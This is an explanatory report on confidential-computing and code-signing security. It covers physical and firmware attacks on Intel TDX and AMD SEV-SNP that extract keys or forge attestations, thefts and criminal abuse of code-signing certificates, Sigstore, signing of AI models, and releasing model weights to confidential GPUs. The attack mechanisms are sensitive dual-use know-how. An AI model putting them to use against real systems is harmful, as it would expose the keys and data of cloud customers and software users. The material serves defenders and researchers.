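A real 256-bit k would have 64 such pieces. An attacker who has all of k can calculate the private key from the signing equation. Recording a single signature was enough to recover the key, and Intel's attestation rated the machine as fully up to date throughout.

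The team also attacked AMD's Zen 5, which has a feature called Ciphertext Hiding that stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. An interposer gets around this by reading the ciphertext from the wires. The researchers used one to extract signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's code was designed so that its timing doesn't depend on the key, the precaution Trail of Bits recommends for Nitro Enclaves. This didn't protect the keys because the attackers were comparing encrypted data, not measuring time.

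Intel lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6 as affected. It told the researchers that new microcode can't change how the memory encryption works, so servers already in use will remain vulnerable.

### Why one stolen key endangers other machines

Suppose a company runs 1,000 confidential virtual machines in a well-guarded data centre. They all need the same data key, which the company's key service releases to any up-to-date Intel processor that attests to running the right program.

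An attacker buys a similar server, extracts its certification key at home and uses the key to sign a statement that the server is running the right program. The signature is valid and traces back to Intel, so the key service sends the data key. The attacker can now decrypt any of the company's encrypted files they can obtain, without anyone having touched the 1,000 machines or broken their memory encryption.

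The same stolen key works against any other service that accepts this kind of processor. Chuang and colleagues examined BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure that handles transactions worth millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected.

The company can protect itself with a list of approved machines, as Secret Network does. If its key service accepts only the company's own 1,000 processors, a key stolen from another server is useless, but every replacement server must be added to the list before it can work.

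Protecting the attestation key alone wouldn't be enough either. Chuang and colleagues also read a Secret Network node's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key, without forging an attestation.

### The right software on the wrong machine

An attestation can mislead even when nobody has stolen a key. It shows that genuine hardware is running a certain program, but many confidential virtual machines may be running that program.

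Ordinary TLS uses a certificate to show that a browser has reached the intended site, such as a hospital's. Attested TLS adds evidence about the software running there. Suppose a patient's device accepts any machine that attests to running the hospital's program. An attacker who can redirect the connection starts the same program on a second genuine server and sends the patient there. The attestation is fresh and accurate, but the patient is connected to a server the attacker owns, which may be fitted with an interposer. The vulnerability recorded in 2026 as CVE-2026-33697 concerns this gap in attested TLS, where the attestation proves what software is running but not which machine the patient has reached.

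In a related attack, the attacker presents one machine's genuine attestation as another's. Chuang and colleagues did this with an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer.

Software can prevent forwarding by including the connection's public key in the signed statement, much as AWS's enclaves do. Only the machine with the matching private key can then complete the connection.

That doesn't help the patient, whose device really is connected to the attacker's server. The device also has to check that the server belongs to the hospital, using either a certificate issued to the hospital or a list of the hospital's processors. If it uses a certificate, the certificate's private key must not be available to everyone who can start the same program.

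### Fabricked: a protection table that was never filled in

An AMD server processor consists of several chips in one package. A network called the Infinity Fabric connects the chips and routes each request, based on its address, to a memory module or to a device such as a network card.

When the server starts, the PSP sets the routes to memory. It then starts the main processor, which runs the UEFI, the boot firmware that comes with the motherboard. The UEFI sets the routes to devices, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices there are. Finally, it signals the PSP to lock the settings. AMD's security model treats the UEFI as untrusted, since a cloud provider may have written it.

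Schlüter and colleagues found that the PSP never checked whether the UEFI had requested the lock. They modified their test server's firmware to skip the request, so the device routes could still be changed. This alone would have done little harm, because AMD's protection doesn't depend on data stored in devices.

But because of a second flaw, the fabric checked the device routes first when the PSP accessed memory. The researchers could therefore add a device route that covered the Reverse Map Table's addresses and led nowhere. The PSP wrote the table's protective entries, the fabric discarded them, and the PSP reported that SEV-SNP was ready. The table still contained whatever the hypervisor had put there. Since the table also protects itself, the hypervisor could leave it writable and change it later.

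The researchers used this access in two ways. One was to turn on a confidential virtual machine's debugging setting, which lets the hypervisor have the PSP decrypt the machine's memory. The setting is stored in an encrypted page. The attackers could not write a chosen value into that page, but any change to the ciphertext scrambles a block of settings at random. The debugging bit then has a 50 per cent chance of being on, so the attack should take two attempts on average. In 1,006 trials, it took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The virtual machine had already passed attestation and couldn't detect the change.

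The settings page also holds the measurement for attestation, which the PSP calculates once, when the virtual machine starts. The researchers started an unaltered virtual machine and copied its encrypted measurement. They then started an altered one and replayed the old ciphertext by pasting it over the new measurement. Every time, the PSP signed a report that the original software was running.

AMD learned of the flaws in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD's advisory also lists firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4, which the researchers couldn't test because they had no suitable motherboards. They also didn't try the attack on rented cloud servers, partly because faulty firmware could have permanently disabled one.

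The researchers also point out that cloud providers have to receive such fixes first so they can install them, even though the provider may be the attacker the customer is worried about. Customers should therefore require the corrected firmware version in the attestation instead of relying on the provider's claim to have installed it.

Intel does not trust the motherboard's firmware either. Schlüter and colleagues cite a review of TDX by Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, that found no comparable weakness. They could not test Intel's system themselves because its checks are secret, so the lack of a known attack is weaker evidence of security than it would be for a design that outsiders can examine.

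### Other software attacks on AMD

Requiring a new firmware version works only if nobody can forge an attestation that a machine with old firmware has the new version. AMD's processors derive a different attestation key for each firmware version from a secret seed in the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted that seed from EPYC Milan (Zen 3) processors without physical access. Someone with the seed can calculate the key for any version and forge an attestation that an unpatched server has the latest fix.

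XCA's *Mior* (2026), published in September, describes another software attack that exploits routing in the Infinity Fabric. It redirects the PSP's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The device can return the answers the PSP expects during its checks, while the real protections remain unset. A malicious hypervisor can then again change memory or forge attestations.

A virtual machine's private keys may be at risk even if its protection table is intact. Many processors can run two programs at once on each core. *StackWarp* describes an attack in which the virtual machine runs on one half of a core while the attacker uses the other half to shift the stack pointer, which marks where the virtual machine's program keeps its working data. The researchers used this attack to recover an RSA private key on SEV-SNP.

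The RSA program they attacked calculates each signature in two halves, one for each secret prime, because that is faster. One wrong half can reveal the key. Take the primes 5 and 11, whose product is 55, and let a signature be correct if its cube leaves the message as the remainder after division by 55. For the message 2, the correct signature is 18. If a disturbance spoils the half that belongs to 11, the program may output 8 instead. Then

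8³ − 2 = 510

and the largest number that divides both 510 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes.

A program can catch this by checking each signature before releasing it. *StackWarp* also affects fully patched Zen 5 processors, and the paper calls for a change to the microcode or hardware. Until then, a provider can turn off core sharing, though this reduces performance somewhat.

### DDRop: making a write disappear

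Battering RAM, an attack that appeared alongside WireTap, used a board that behaved normally while the server started and passed the checks, then redirected protected addresses to locations the attacker controlled. According to The Hacker News (2025), it worked on servers with DDR4 memory. This redirection is impractical on the newer DDR5 because it sends its commands in a different form.

De Meulemeester and colleagues found another way to interfere with DDR5. Their board causes an error in a command to the memory module. The module discards the faulty command and reports the error, but the board blocks the report. The processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

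TEE.fail had to slow the memory down so that its analyser could keep up, which an operator might notice. DDRop runs at full speed, and someone can install it in minutes and do the rest in software. The $159 price for parts is based on a batch of ten and excludes assembly and research, but the team has published the designs, so the next attacker won't have to repeat the research.

To attack TDX, the researchers start their own confidential virtual machine and prepare the contents of one page of memory. When the hypervisor assigns that page to the machine's page tables, the TDX module issues writes to clear it, but DDRop drops them. The prepared ciphertext stays and decrypts into page-table entries that the researchers chose, which let their machine reach any physical address in the server.

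The attackers' next step depends on how TDX is set up. In the default mode, logical integrity, they can corrupt another virtual machine's settings. As with Fabricked, each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of turning on debugging. Once it is on, they copy the victim's readable memory, including any private keys, and restore the original ciphertext. The victim keeps running and its attestation is unchanged.

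Cryptographic integrity, an optional and stricter mode, prevents one virtual machine from tampering with data encrypted under another's key. Intel offers it on 5th-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores. It doesn't stop the attackers from changing their own virtual machine, because its data is already encrypted under the right key. They can put a backdoor in that machine and overwrite its measurement with that of a trusted program, and TDX will attest that the machine is running the trusted program. A customer who relies on that attestation and sends a data key gives it to the attackers, with or without cryptographic integrity.

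SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD as more limited. DDRop can interfere with AMD's confidential virtual machines, but the researchers report forged attestations only for Intel. Both companies' systems still lack the freshness check.

### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the attacks work. Intel says AES-XTS gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access to the hardware, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel published this limit in 2021 and did not plan to register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. Its position did not change after TEE.fail. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.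 According to SC Media, both companies also said that DDRop is out of scope because it is a physical attack.

The researchers reply that people use the technology so they don't have to trust whoever runs the hardware. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain projects that let anyone run a node and adopted this hardware for that reason. De Meulemeester and colleagues make the same point about clouds, where confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the provider. They name three ways an attacker could reach the hardware: a technician or contractor could install the board, someone could add it before the server is delivered, or a government could order the provider to allow access.

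Intel and AMD are right that their technical papers stated the limits before the attacks, and a customer who read them carefully would not have expected protection from an interposer. But keeping attackers out of the building doesn't help a customer who fears the cloud provider, since the provider owns the building. For that customer, the promise holds only against a provider that would attack through software but would not open a server. Some providers may well fit that description, because a rogue administrator can change software more easily than hardware, but others, such as one under a court order, do not.

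The security model also determines which flaws get fixed. Fabricked and DDRop both produce forged attestations, which are equally harmful to anyone who relies on them. AMD issued updates for Fabricked because the attack needed only software that AMD had promised to defend against.

Cloud providers guard their data centres and restrict access to server rooms, which makes it much harder for an outsider to fit an interposer. Fitting one also normally requires switching the server off and removing a memory module, which cameras and maintenance records may show. A customer who mainly fears remote intruders can reasonably rely on this physical security to protect against TEE.fail and DDRop, but not against Fabricked.

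Guards can't find a board that was already inside a server when it was delivered unless someone inspects the server. They also can't stop an attacker from forging an attestation on a server in the attacker's own garage.

The customer therefore needs to know where a processor is as well as what it runs. Intel says a server's owner can use the server's platform certificate during attestation to show which machines it controls. After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began checking a node's cloud or processor, as Secret Network does. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying a confidential virtual machine to a particular data centre. In each case, somebody has to vouch for the location, and usually only the provider can. A provider under a secret government order could still truthfully confirm that the server is in its own data centre.

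A confidential virtual machine keeps its keys in memory modules that technicians must be able to replace. An owner who is worried about physical access and only needs signatures can keep the private key in an HSM and have the virtual machine send it signing requests.

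## Code-signing keys in automated build systems

Publishers who want Windows to recognise their signatures have had to keep new signing keys in hardware since 1 June 2023. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), certificate authorities must ensure that a customer's private key is "generated, stored, and used in a suitable Hardware Crypto Module". The device must be certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 2 or higher, or to Common Criteria EAL 4+. Level 2 doesn't require the alarms of a data-centre HSM, so a USB token can qualify. Certificate authorities can't inspect every customer's office, so they rely on a contract and on evidence such as a report from an auditor who watched the customer create the key.

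### Stolen key files

Before the rule, only extended validation (EV) certificates, which involve a stricter identity check, required hardware. Morton (2022) explains in *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* that other publishers could create the key in software and easily share copies. They typically kept the key and its certificate in one password-protected file. People often call that file "the certificate", although the certificate itself is public and useless to a thief without the key.

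In February 2022, the group Lapsus$ stole data from the chip maker NVIDIA and leaked two code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired years earlier, but for compatibility, Windows still loaded some drivers signed with expired certificates. Malware signed with the leaked keys appeared within days.

On 6 December 2022, an intruder stole encrypted key files from GitHub, a company that hosts source code (GitHub, 2023). The intruder used the access token of a machine account, which is an account for programs rather than people, to copy the repositories (project folders) of two GitHub applications, GitHub Desktop and Atom. These repositories contained the key files for the automated build. GitHub found no sign that the intruder had decrypted them, but a thief with a copy of an encrypted file can guess passwords indefinitely. The build job also needed the password,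 so GitHub must have kept it somewhere the job could read.

Three of the stolen certificates were still valid. Two were for Windows and expired within two months, but the third, from Apple, would have lasted until 2027. GitHub revoked all three on 2 February 2023, and ten versions of GitHub Desktop for Mac stopped working.

The CA/Browser Forum had already adopted the hardware rule by the time of the GitHub theft. An earlier edition of its requirements, *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Code Signing*, set the rule to start on 15 November 2022, but the Forum later postponed the start to June 2023.

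In 2025 the Forum also cut the maximum lifetime of these certificates from 39 months to 460 days, starting with those issued on 1 March 2026. Microsoft proposed the change, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) records no votes against it. Someone who steals a key can now make new signatures for at most about 15 months, unless the owner keeps the same key at renewal.

Publishers usually add a timestamp to their signatures, which is a signed statement from a timestamp authority that the signature existed at a certain time. If that time falls within the certificate's lifetime, Windows accepts the signature even after the certificate expires. Without a timestamp, an installer would fail the check once its publisher's certificate expired.

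### How a build job reaches the key

A build system fetches source code, compiles and tests it, and signs the result, often many times a day. Each build may run on a new cloud virtual machine that exists for only a few minutes, so nobody can plug a USB token into it or type a PIN. Publishers therefore moved their keys to cloud HSMs, or to signing services that run HSMs for them, and gave the build system a credential for requesting signatures. An intruder can no longer copy the key but can use the credential to request signatures on malicious code.

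The simplest credential is a fixed access key. Someone saves it in the build service's settings, and the service passes it to each job. The key works until someone revokes it, and it often works from any computer, so a copy forgotten in a log file may be useful to a thief for years.

Many build services make it unnecessary to store a credential. When a job starts, the service signs a token that names the repository, the branch (the line of development) and the job. The cloud provider checks the token against the publisher's rules and issues a credential that typically expires after an hour or less. That is still plenty of time for an intruder. At AWS's default limit of 1,000 RSA requests a second, an hour allows

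1,000 × 3,600 = 3.6 million signatures.

A build job's instructions are usually stored in the repository with the source code. Anyone who can edit them can add a step that signs another file, and the HSM will receive that request with a genuine credential. Publishers can reduce this risk by issuing the credential only to jobs on a protected branch, where every change needs a colleague's approval. But most jobs also download third-party libraries and tools, which can change without anyone editing the instructions.

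### OpenAI replaces its certificates twice

On 31 March 2026, a job that signs OpenAI's Mac software downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a popular JavaScript library. Attackers had taken over a maintainer's account and published two versions with a backdoor. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026) reports that Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes the incident to the job's configuration. The job identified one of its components by a label that can be moved to different code, instead of by the hash of an exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages. A three-day minimum, for example, would have made it ignore a version published that day.

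OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not copied the signing key, partly because of when the malware ran and when the key entered the job, but it treated the key as stolen anyway. OpenAI's description suggests that the job received the key itself, not just permission to use it. Apple issues its own certificates for Mac software and lets developers keep the keys in files. If the key had been in an HSM, the malware might still have requested signatures, but OpenAI could have checked the HSM's log for them and kept the key if it found none.

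Apple's notarization system allowed OpenAI to wait until 8 May to revoke the old certificate, which gave users four weeks to update. Developers submit Mac programs to Apple for an automated scan, and by default macOS blocks downloaded programs that haven't passed it. OpenAI reviewed every notarization under the old certificate, found nothing unexpected, and stopped new ones. Someone with a stolen key could then still have signed a fake ChatGPT app, but most Macs would have blocked it.

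On 13 May OpenAI announced that it was again replacing signing certificates. According to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), malware from a different poisoned library had infected two employees' devices and copied credentials from repositories the employees could read. Those repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products, and OpenAI lists its Windows, macOS, iOS and Android signing keys as affected. It had been introducing stricter package settings since the Axios attack, but these two devices didn't have them yet. OpenAI again found no misuse.

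OpenAI does not say whether the Windows key at risk was held in hardware or in a file. If a public certificate authority issued the certificate after June 2023, the key should have been in hardware, and the repository should have held at most a credential for using it. A certificate issued just before then could have remained valid until August 2026, so the key could also have been in an old file.

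A publisher can give the credential to a separate signing job that receives the finished program and downloads nothing else. A compromised library in the build job then can't reach the key or the credential, but it can still alter the program, and the signing job will sign the altered version.

### Criminals as customers of a signing service

Microsoft's Artifact Signing, formerly called Trusted Signing, keeps the customer's private key and issues the certificates. Each certificate is valid for only 72 hours and is replaced automatically, but customers prove their identity only once. A small publisher can use the service to meet the hardware rule without buying any hardware.

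Criminals also used the service to sign malware. In March 2025, SC Media's *Malware code-signed using Microsoft Trusted Signing service* reported a growing number of malicious programs with three-day certificates. That autumn, a ransomware group that Microsoft calls Vanilla Tempest signed fake Microsoft Teams installers. The Hacker News' *Rhysida Ransomware Campaign* (2025) reports that the group also used signing services from SSL.com, DigiCert and GlobalSign, so those companies' identity checks failed too. Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates in October, and SecurityWeek expected the group to return with new ones.

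By then Vanilla Tempest was already a customer of Fox Tempest, a group that signed malware for others. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a website where criminals paid thousands of dollars to upload a file and get it back signed. Fox Tempest had set up hundreds of Azure accounts and subscriptions, very likely with stolen American and Canadian identities, and obtained over 1,000 certificates in about a year. Spread evenly, that would have given it

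1,000 × 3 ÷ 365 ≈ 8

valid certificates at any moment. A short lifetime does little against someone who can keep getting new certificates.

As far as anyone has reported, the HSMs worked correctly. Fox Tempest didn't need to steal a key or break into a publisher's build system, because it had its own accounts under false names. Under the Forum's rules, a code-signing certificate identifies the publisher, not a particular program, so even a correct identity check is no evidence that the software is harmless.

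### What revocation achieved

Because of timestamps, malware signed with a 72-hour certificate can still pass the signature check months later, so the certificate authority has to revoke the certificate with effect from the signing date or earlier. One of Fox Tempest's certificates was valid from 19 to 22 February 2026. Suppose a customer used it to sign and timestamp malware on 20 February, and Microsoft discovered this on 1 March. A revocation effective from 1 March would leave the signature valid, so Microsoft would have to backdate the revocation to 20 February or earlier.

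Backdating a revocation can also disable legitimate software if an intruder has misused a real publisher's key. In minutes published by the CA/Browser Forum (2026), a Microsoft representative points out that a publisher may have used one certificate to sign millions of pieces of software. She also says the rules lack clear guidance on when and how quickly to backdate. Short-lived certificates reduce the disruption because revoking one affects at most three days of a publisher's work.

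Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that Fox Tempest kept adapting as Microsoft closed its accounts and revoked its certificates. In February 2026 the group started giving customers access to rented virtual machines where they could have their files signed. Microsoft went to court in May, seized the website and took hundreds of the machines offline. Customers complained about poor access, and Fox Tempest tried to move them to another company's signing service. Revocation alone hadn't stopped the business in a year, though it had made it more expensive to run.

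In April 2026, an attacker obtained certificates from DigiCert, a large certificate authority, without setting up fake customers. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* reports that the attacker sent DigiCert's support staff a malicious file disguised as a screenshot. The attacker could then use a support portal to read the codes that customers use to collect ordered certificates. Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware* quotes DigiCert's admission that a code and an approved order were enough to obtain the certificate. The rule requiring keys to be kept in hardware didn't help, because the attacker could get a new certificate in a customer's name without touching the customer's existing key.

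DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and explicitly linked 27 of them to the attacker, according to SecurityWeek. Outsiders had reported 11 of those 27 for signing malware. The training institute SANS notes that DigiCert revoked the certificates within a day of discovering them and backdated the revocation to the day of issue, so even the earliest malicious signatures became invalid.

### Sigstore: a new key for each signature

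Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, removes the need to store a signing key. The signing program creates a key pair in ordinary memory. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, or an automated job uses the login token from its build service. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties the public key to that login. The program signs the file, records the signature in a public log and deletes the private key.

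As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows, the recipient specifies the expected signer and the login provider that should have confirmed the signer's identity. The verification program compares both with the certificate and checks that the signature was made during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid, so someone who steals the key an hour later can't use it to make a signature that passes.

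| | Key in the publisher's cloud HSM | Microsoft Artifact Signing | Sigstore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private key during signing | In the HSM | In Microsoft's service | In the job's memory |
| Certificate lifetime | Up to 460 days | 72 hours | 10 minutes |
| What the build job needs | Credential for the HSM | Credential for the service | Login token |
| Public log of signatures | No | No | Yes |
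| Windows recognises the signature | Yes | Yes | No |

Sigstore still depends on online keys, but the publisher no longer has to guard them. Sigstore has to protect the keys of its certificate authority and its log, and a login provider has to protect the key that signs its tokens. Anyone with a copy of a token-signing key like the one stolen from Microsoft could sign as any of that provider's users, although the false signatures would appear in the public log. Anyone can also see in the log who signed something and when, which a company may not want before a product launch.

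A login is weak evidence if malware is already running inside a genuine job, because the malware can use the job's own login and the log entry will name the right repository and look normal. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, says the malware behind OpenAI's second incident could reportedly create valid build attestations, which are signed statements about how a package was made.

### Signing an AI model

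An AI model usually consists of several files, including the weights, settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a common format for signing them together. The specification comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing program hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest:

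hᵢ = Hash(fileᵢ)

manifest = (name₁, h₁), (name₂, h₂), …

signature = Sign(private key, manifest)

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the manifest and signature go into one separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged.

Signing a large model puts little load on an HSM, because the publisher's own server can hash the model and the HSM then makes a single signature. At 2 GB a second, hashing the 2 TB model from the AWS example takes about 17 minutes. The format also works with company certificates, plain key pairs and Sigstore, so an HSM is optional.

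To check the model, the recipient's program verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares the hashes with those in the manifest, according to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software that accompanies the format. The check fails if even one weight has changed. But a server can still load an unsigned model unless its owner requires the check. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the format, says NVIDIA and Google are adopting it for their model collections.

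Recipients also need to know whose signature to expect. Someone who replaces a model on a download site can sign the replacement with their own key, and a check that accepts any valid signature will pass it. The signature on an old version with a known fault also remains valid.

A signature from the right publisher shows where the model came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The model may still be dangerous, for example if somebody tampered with the training data or altered the weights before the publisher signed them. Signing also doesn't hide the weights, so a developer who wants to keep them secret has to encrypt them and decide which machines may have the data key.

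## Releasing AI model weights to a confidential GPU

An HSM can use a private key without revealing it because signing is a small, fixed calculation. Using a model's weights takes far more work. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active weight. Many large models activate only some of their weights for each token. If a model has a trillion weights and 50 billion of them are active, one token takes

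50 billion × 2 = 100 billion operations.

At 2 bytes per weight, the hardware also has to read 100 GB from memory. No HSM offers such an operation, and the HSM card that ScaleTrust tested had about 2 MB of key storage.

A server has to decrypt an AI model's weights on the chips that compute with them, usually GPUs. Homomorphic encryption would let the server compute with encrypted weights, but it is not yet practical at the scale and speed that AI models need, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The model's owner can still decide which GPUs receive the weights and try to keep everyone else out of those GPUs' memory.

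### Three parties and one program

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties. The model owner wants to keep the weights secret. The user sends questions or documents and wants to keep them and the answers private. The cloud provider runs the machines and wants to assure the other two that it can't read the weights or the user's data. A system can protect the weights, the user's data or both. If it protects only the weights, the user's connection may end at one of the provider's ordinary servers, which can read the questions.

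All three parties depend on the program that decrypts the weights and runs the model inside the protected environment. The program can't contain secrets, because anyone who has its image could extract them. It has to obtain the data key after it starts, through attested release, as with AWS's enclaves. Since the program is not secret, all parties can inspect its source code. If the build is reproducible, they can also compile the code themselves and check that the result is identical to the file on the server.

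The owner must choose where to run the key service that releases the data key. The cloud provider's service is the easiest choice, but the provider could bypass the service's rules, and so could an intruder who takes over the owner's cloud account. Running the key service on the owner's machine avoids these risks, but the owner has to protect the keys and write code that checks attestations correctly. The key service can also run inside the protected environment so that the key never leaves it, but some of these environments have no permanent storage. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

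### From power-on to decrypted weights

According to the blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, NVIDIA's H100 became the first GPU to support confidential computing when it shipped with the feature in July 2023. The feature works only with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced them together from patents, talks, open-source drivers and experiments.

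The GPU has its own root of trust. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the chip. When the GPU starts, a small security processor inside it checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The GPU then derives an attestation key from a secret in the chip and the measurements of its firmware. The identity key certifies the attestation key, and a chain of certificates connects the identity key to NVIDIA.

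Next, the GPU and its driver in the confidential virtual machine establish a shared secret and derive session keys from it. Gu and colleagues list 44 session keys on an H100, with separate keys for commands, data and error reports. The GPU also turns on a firewall that blocks the host from most of the GPU's memory and control registers.

The virtual machine then checks the GPU. It sends a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing 64 measurements. The virtual machine checks with NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, downloads the expected measurements for the installed driver and firmware versions, and compares them with those in the report.

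The owner's key service needs evidence about both chips. The processor's attestation shows which software the virtual machine is running, and the GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode. If both are acceptable, the key service encrypts the data key for the virtual machine and sends it.

The virtual machine decrypts the weights with the data key and immediately re-encrypts them with a session key. It puts the result in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches the encrypted weights over PCIe, the connection between a processor and its expansion cards, and decrypts them into its protected memory. Both sides count the messages, so the GPU rejects any old message that the host resends.

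| Place | Can someone reading it see the weights? | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage and network | No | Encryption with the data key |
| Inside the processor | Yes | Isolation of the virtual machine |
| Server's memory modules | No | The processor's memory encryption |
| Staging buffer and PCIe | No | Encryption with a session key |
| GPU memory | Yes | Firewall and the chip's packaging |
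| Links between GPUs, Hopper generation | Yes, if weights cross them | None against someone tapping the link |
| Links between GPUs, Blackwell generation | No | Encryption of the link |

The weights are therefore in plaintext in two places, first in the processor and then in the GPU's memory for as long as the model runs. Gu and colleagues, who studied the security, write that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU works on them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe weights there as encrypted, but they measured only speed and took the security for granted.

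GPU memory is still harder to tap than server memory. It sits in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker can't insert an interposer under a removable module, as TEE.fail did. The attacker would have to open the package, which would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA's security model doesn't cover such attacks.

Large models don't fit on one GPU, so they run on several GPUs connected by links called NVLink. These links mostly carry intermediate results, which can reveal a user's data, but software may also move weights across them. The H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, and Blackwell is the next generation.

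### What researchers could verify

Gu and colleagues tested a single H100 with an AMD processor. They recorded the driver's calls, read the staging buffers from the hypervisor as a hostile host would, and looked for anything left unprotected.

The firewall blocked nearly all of the host's access to the GPU's control space. When the researchers tried to read 4.2 million positions in it, about 333,000 returned a value in normal mode, but only 1,042 did in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 positions do, so outsiders can't tell whether access to them is harmless.

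The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves the headers readable. A hostile host can see which commands are in progress and change the pointers to the next one, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The time a transfer takes can reveal its size. The signal that the GPU has finished erasing memory is also unprotected, so a host might fake it. None of these weaknesses exposed any model weights. The researchers reported them to NVIDIA.

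However, the researchers couldn't inspect how weights are copied to the GPU. Programs do this with CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs, and its main components are closed source. The researchers saw CUDA fetch session keys and call encryption functions, but had to infer the rest from what a secure design would require.

Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from a Blackwell GPU to the virtual machine and counted 8.44 GiB passing through the decryption function. This suggests that bulk copies are encrypted, at least in that direction. It doesn't show that the closed software handles its keys correctly or never writes anything else to the staging buffer.

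### How much speed it costs

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in showing that the protection slows models down only a little. On a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight Blackwell B200 GPUs, they ran each test twice, once with confidential mode on for both the processors and the GPUs and once with it off. The table shows how many fewer tokens per second the confidential runs produced.

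| Model | Bits per weight | GPUs | Setting | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 4 | 8 | Answers of 2,048 tokens | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | 4 | Answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | 8 | Answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8 | 8 | Inputs of about 4,000 tokens | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8 | 8 | Inputs of about 32,000 tokens | 1.9% |
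| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion weights | 4 | 1 | 16 to 64 requests at once | 1.7 to 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4 | 1 | Patched software, ten text lengths | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 1 | Unpatched software | 34.4 to 38.9% |

The MiniMax tests used inputs of 1,024 tokens and 32 requests at once. All the tests in the table ran on versions of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. The company's figure of 1 to 3 per cent is fair for a well-tuned server that writes long answers. The figure should be higher for a service that reads a document and replies with one sentence.

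Encrypting the weights hardly contributes to these losses, because they cross PCIe only once, when the model loads. Much of the delay comes from commands. Each one takes about 12.3 microseconds longer to reach the GPU in confidential mode. In a test with the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model and another serving program, vLLM, the processor sent about 185 commands for each round of tokens, which gives

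185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds.

A round took 4.5 milliseconds without protection, so this delay cut throughput by a third. Software can avoid most of the delay by recording a sequence of commands and sending them together. In a synthetic test, this reduced the confidential mode's slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

Unpatched SGLang loses time in a different way. It normally copies one round of tokens from the GPU while the next round is running. In confidential mode, this copy blocks the program, and the GPU sits idle until the copy finishes. A patch fixes this by moving the copy to a separate thread.

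Encrypting NVLink reduces the bandwidth between GPUs by 10 to 18 per cent, and software can't remove this loss. It slows a model more when the model's GPUs have to exchange results more often. Encryption slowed MiniMax-M2.7 less on four GPUs than on eight, and the model ran nearly as fast on four.

Loading also takes longer. Encrypted transfers to a GPU ran at 3.5 to 10 GB a second in different tests, compared with 51.6 GB a second without encryption. A trillion-weight model stored at 1 byte per weight and split across eight GPUs would put 125 GB on each, which would take 13 to 36 seconds to copy with encryption instead of about 2.4. The delay matters mainly for servers that often switch models.

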